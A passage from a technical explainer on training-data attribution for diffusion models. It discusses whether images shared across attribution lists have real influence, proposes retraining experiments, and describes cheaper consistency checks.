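| D-TRAK | 2.9 | 3.7 | 0.79 | 1.2 |
| K-FAC influence functions | 3.0 | 4.4 | 0.67 | 1.2 |

The standard errors are about 0.5 for the two-class subset and 0.3 to 0.5 for the full dataset, so most differences between the attribution methods are within the margin of error. Removing five times as many random images barely increased the loss further. Most of the rise in the random row therefore probably comes from retraining itself, since the original model generated the picture and may fit it unusually well.

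None of these experiments shows which images on a list caused the change. If a truck's list has 40 images that are also on the frog's list and 960 that aren't, the 960 could have caused the whole change.

Researchers could still use the retrained models to test whether shared images have real influence, without any further training. They could regenerate the frog with the model retrained without the truck's list, and repeat this for every pair of outputs. If shared images do have real influence, the frog should change more when its list has more images in common with the removed list. The comparison would need to account for how similar the outputs are, because two trucks might depend on many of the same unlisted photographs.

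### Removing images in stages

Retraining the model repeatedly, with more images removed each time, could help distinguish individually important images from interchangeable ones. If a few images matter most, the output should change quickly at first and then more slowly. The output might hardly change at first if fifty near-duplicates support it, until most of them are gone.

The available results mostly fit the first pattern. In the table, removing five times as many images roughly doubled the K-FAC lists' advantage over random removal, from 1.1 to 2.2 thousandths on the two-class subset. Liu and colleagues' half-length TIDE lists kept about four fifths of the full lists' advantage over chance, but their test removed the lists for all outputs together. Neither study removed images in enough steps to show the shape of the curve near the top of the lists.

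### Scoring sets instead of single images

Ranking images one at a time can fill a list with near-duplicates, because each gets a high score for the same information. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) scores a whole set by how much more uncertain the model's prediction would be without that set. The method approximates the trained network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a variance for each prediction.

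A faster version of the method builds the set one image at a time, choosing the image with the highest value of:

(covariance with the output)² / (noise + variance of the image)

After each choice, the method recalculates the covariances and variances to account for what the chosen images already explain. Suppose two near-identical bus photographs each have a covariance of 0.8 with the output, and a road photograph has 0.5. All three have a variance of 1, the noise is 0.1, and the covariance between the two bus photographs is 0.99. Initially, each bus photograph scores 0.58 and the road photograph scores 0.23. After the method chooses one bus photograph, the other's score falls to 0.03. If the road photograph is unrelated to the bus photographs, it keeps its score and is chosen next.

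This makes each list more varied, but it doesn't directly reduce overlap between lists. Two generated trucks could still have the same bus photograph at the top of their lists. Tailor and colleagues tested the method on image and text classifiers, not diffusion models, and didn't measure overlap between outputs.

One of their experiments is still informative about images that rank highly for many outputs. They averaged each CIFAR-10 training image's scores over 500 test images, then trained a classifier on only the 500 training images with the highest averages. With TRAK's scores, the classifier reached 15.7% accuracy, compared with 30.8% for 500 random images. Their own method, which chose a set for all the test images together, reached 35.3%.

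TRAK did poorly partly because it chose too many images from some classes, and balancing the classes improved its result substantially. The experiment also tests whether the selected images are enough to train a model, not whether the full model depended on them. In Wu and colleagues' work on video, fine-tuning on clips that ranked highly for many kinds of motion gave better results than fine-tuning on random clips. High average scores can therefore identify useful training data in some settings and fail badly in others.

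### Removing only the shared images

A decisive test would compare shared images with other images from the same lists. For one attribution method, it could work like this:

1. Make lists for a varied set of outputs, and find the training images that appear on more lists than chance would explain.
2. Train new models without these shared images.
3. Train other models without an equal number of images that are each on only one list, and others without an equal number of random images. Match the classes and, where possible, the ranks of the removed images.
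4. Train some models on the full dataset to measure how much outputs change from retraining alone.
5. Repeat each kind of training with several random seeds, and regenerate all the outputs from their original noise.
6. Measure the change separately for outputs whose lists included the shared images and outputs whose lists didn't.

It would be best to also regenerate a second set of outputs whose lists were not used to choose the shared images. Some images will be on many of the original lists partly by luck, and a second set would reduce this bias.

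The main comparison is between removing shared images and removing random ones:

| Change in outputs that list the shared images | Change in outputs that don't | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Larger than with random removal | Similar to random removal | Real influence on particular outputs |
| Larger than with random removal | Larger than with random removal | Real influence on outputs in general |
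| Similar to random removal | Similar to random removal | An artefact, or images that others can replace |

The experimenters could also remove near-duplicates of the shared images to distinguish between the explanations in the last row. The models trained without list-specific images would show whether an output depends more on its own sources than on the shared ones.

The number of training runs with different seeds matters more than the number of outputs, because all the outputs of one retrained model share the same random variation from training. Suppose the change in an output has a standard deviation of 1 between outputs and 0.3 between training runs. With five runs per condition and 50 outputs per run, the standard error of the difference between two conditions is about 0.21. Generating ten times as many outputs would reduce it only to 0.19, but using 20 runs per condition with 50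 outputs each would reduce it to 0.10.

Running each of the four conditions with five seeds would require only 20 training runs, far fewer than Wang and colleagues' retraining test required. A harder problem is that there may be too few shared images, since removing only 20 or 40 from a large dataset could have a real effect that is too small to detect.

Several experiments have covered parts of this test. *RelatIF* retrained a simple classifier, leaving out one image at a time, and found that some images affected the whole model. *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* found that removing the music clips with the highest average scores had a general effect. Wang and colleagues removed the training images listed as most influential for one output and measured how unrelated pictures changed.

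Zhang and colleagues came closer for images, though they removed whole styles instead of shared images. They used a balanced set of ukiyo-e prints and post-impressionist paintings. Some models trained without one style and others without an equal number of images drawn evenly from both. They then measured the models' denoising errors on new images in each style, using the same noise throughout, and calculated:

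(extra error on the removed style) − (extra error on the remaining style)

Compared with removing random images, removing a style increased the error on that style more than on the other, by 0.00127 for ukiyo-e and 0.00146 for post-impressionism. This is good evidence that the images in a style jointly influence many outputs. But taking the difference between the two styles also cancels any effect that is equal for both, so a test for general influence would need to report the extra error for each style separately.

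They also removed the images that their own attribution method ranked highest and retrained several times. The resulting models differed from the original models more, and in a more consistent direction, than models retrained after removing random images. This suggests the removed images mattered to the model, but the comparison doesn't separate outputs whose attribution lists included those images from outputs whose lists didn't.

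None of these experiments includes every condition needed to decide whether shared images in a diffusion model have real influence, and on which outputs.

### Cheaper checks

Repeating the attribution on a second model, trained on the same data with a different seed, requires only one extra training run. Because of seed consistency, both models should generate nearly the same truck and frog, so their lists can be compared. If the first model's truck list and the second model's frog list still share many images, the overlap isn't an accident of one training run. It could still be an artefact, since an unusual image may have a large gradient in both models.

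The truck's two lists also need to match closely. If the scores from the two models had a correlation of only 0.1, lists of the top 2% of training images would overlap by about 3.4% even for the same truck. Low overlap between the truck and the frog would then be weak evidence that they have different sources, because the method couldn't reliably find the truck's own sources.

Comparing saved copies from different points in one training run takes even less computation, but the results are harder to interpret. Zheng and colleagues found that D-TRAK was most accurate with the final copy of the model, whereas TRAK was more accurate with an earlier one. Shared images that appear only at some points in training may therefore reflect changes in the method's accuracy.

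Another check is to replace the model's weights with random ones and make the lists again. A model with random weights has learned nothing from the training images, so images that still appear on many lists must be there for another reason, such as their brightness or the structure of the network. This check would detect a method that largely ignores what the model has learned. It can't prove that a particular image had no influence, because a photograph with a common layout and plain colours might rank highly with random weights and also have helped the trained model generate many pictures.
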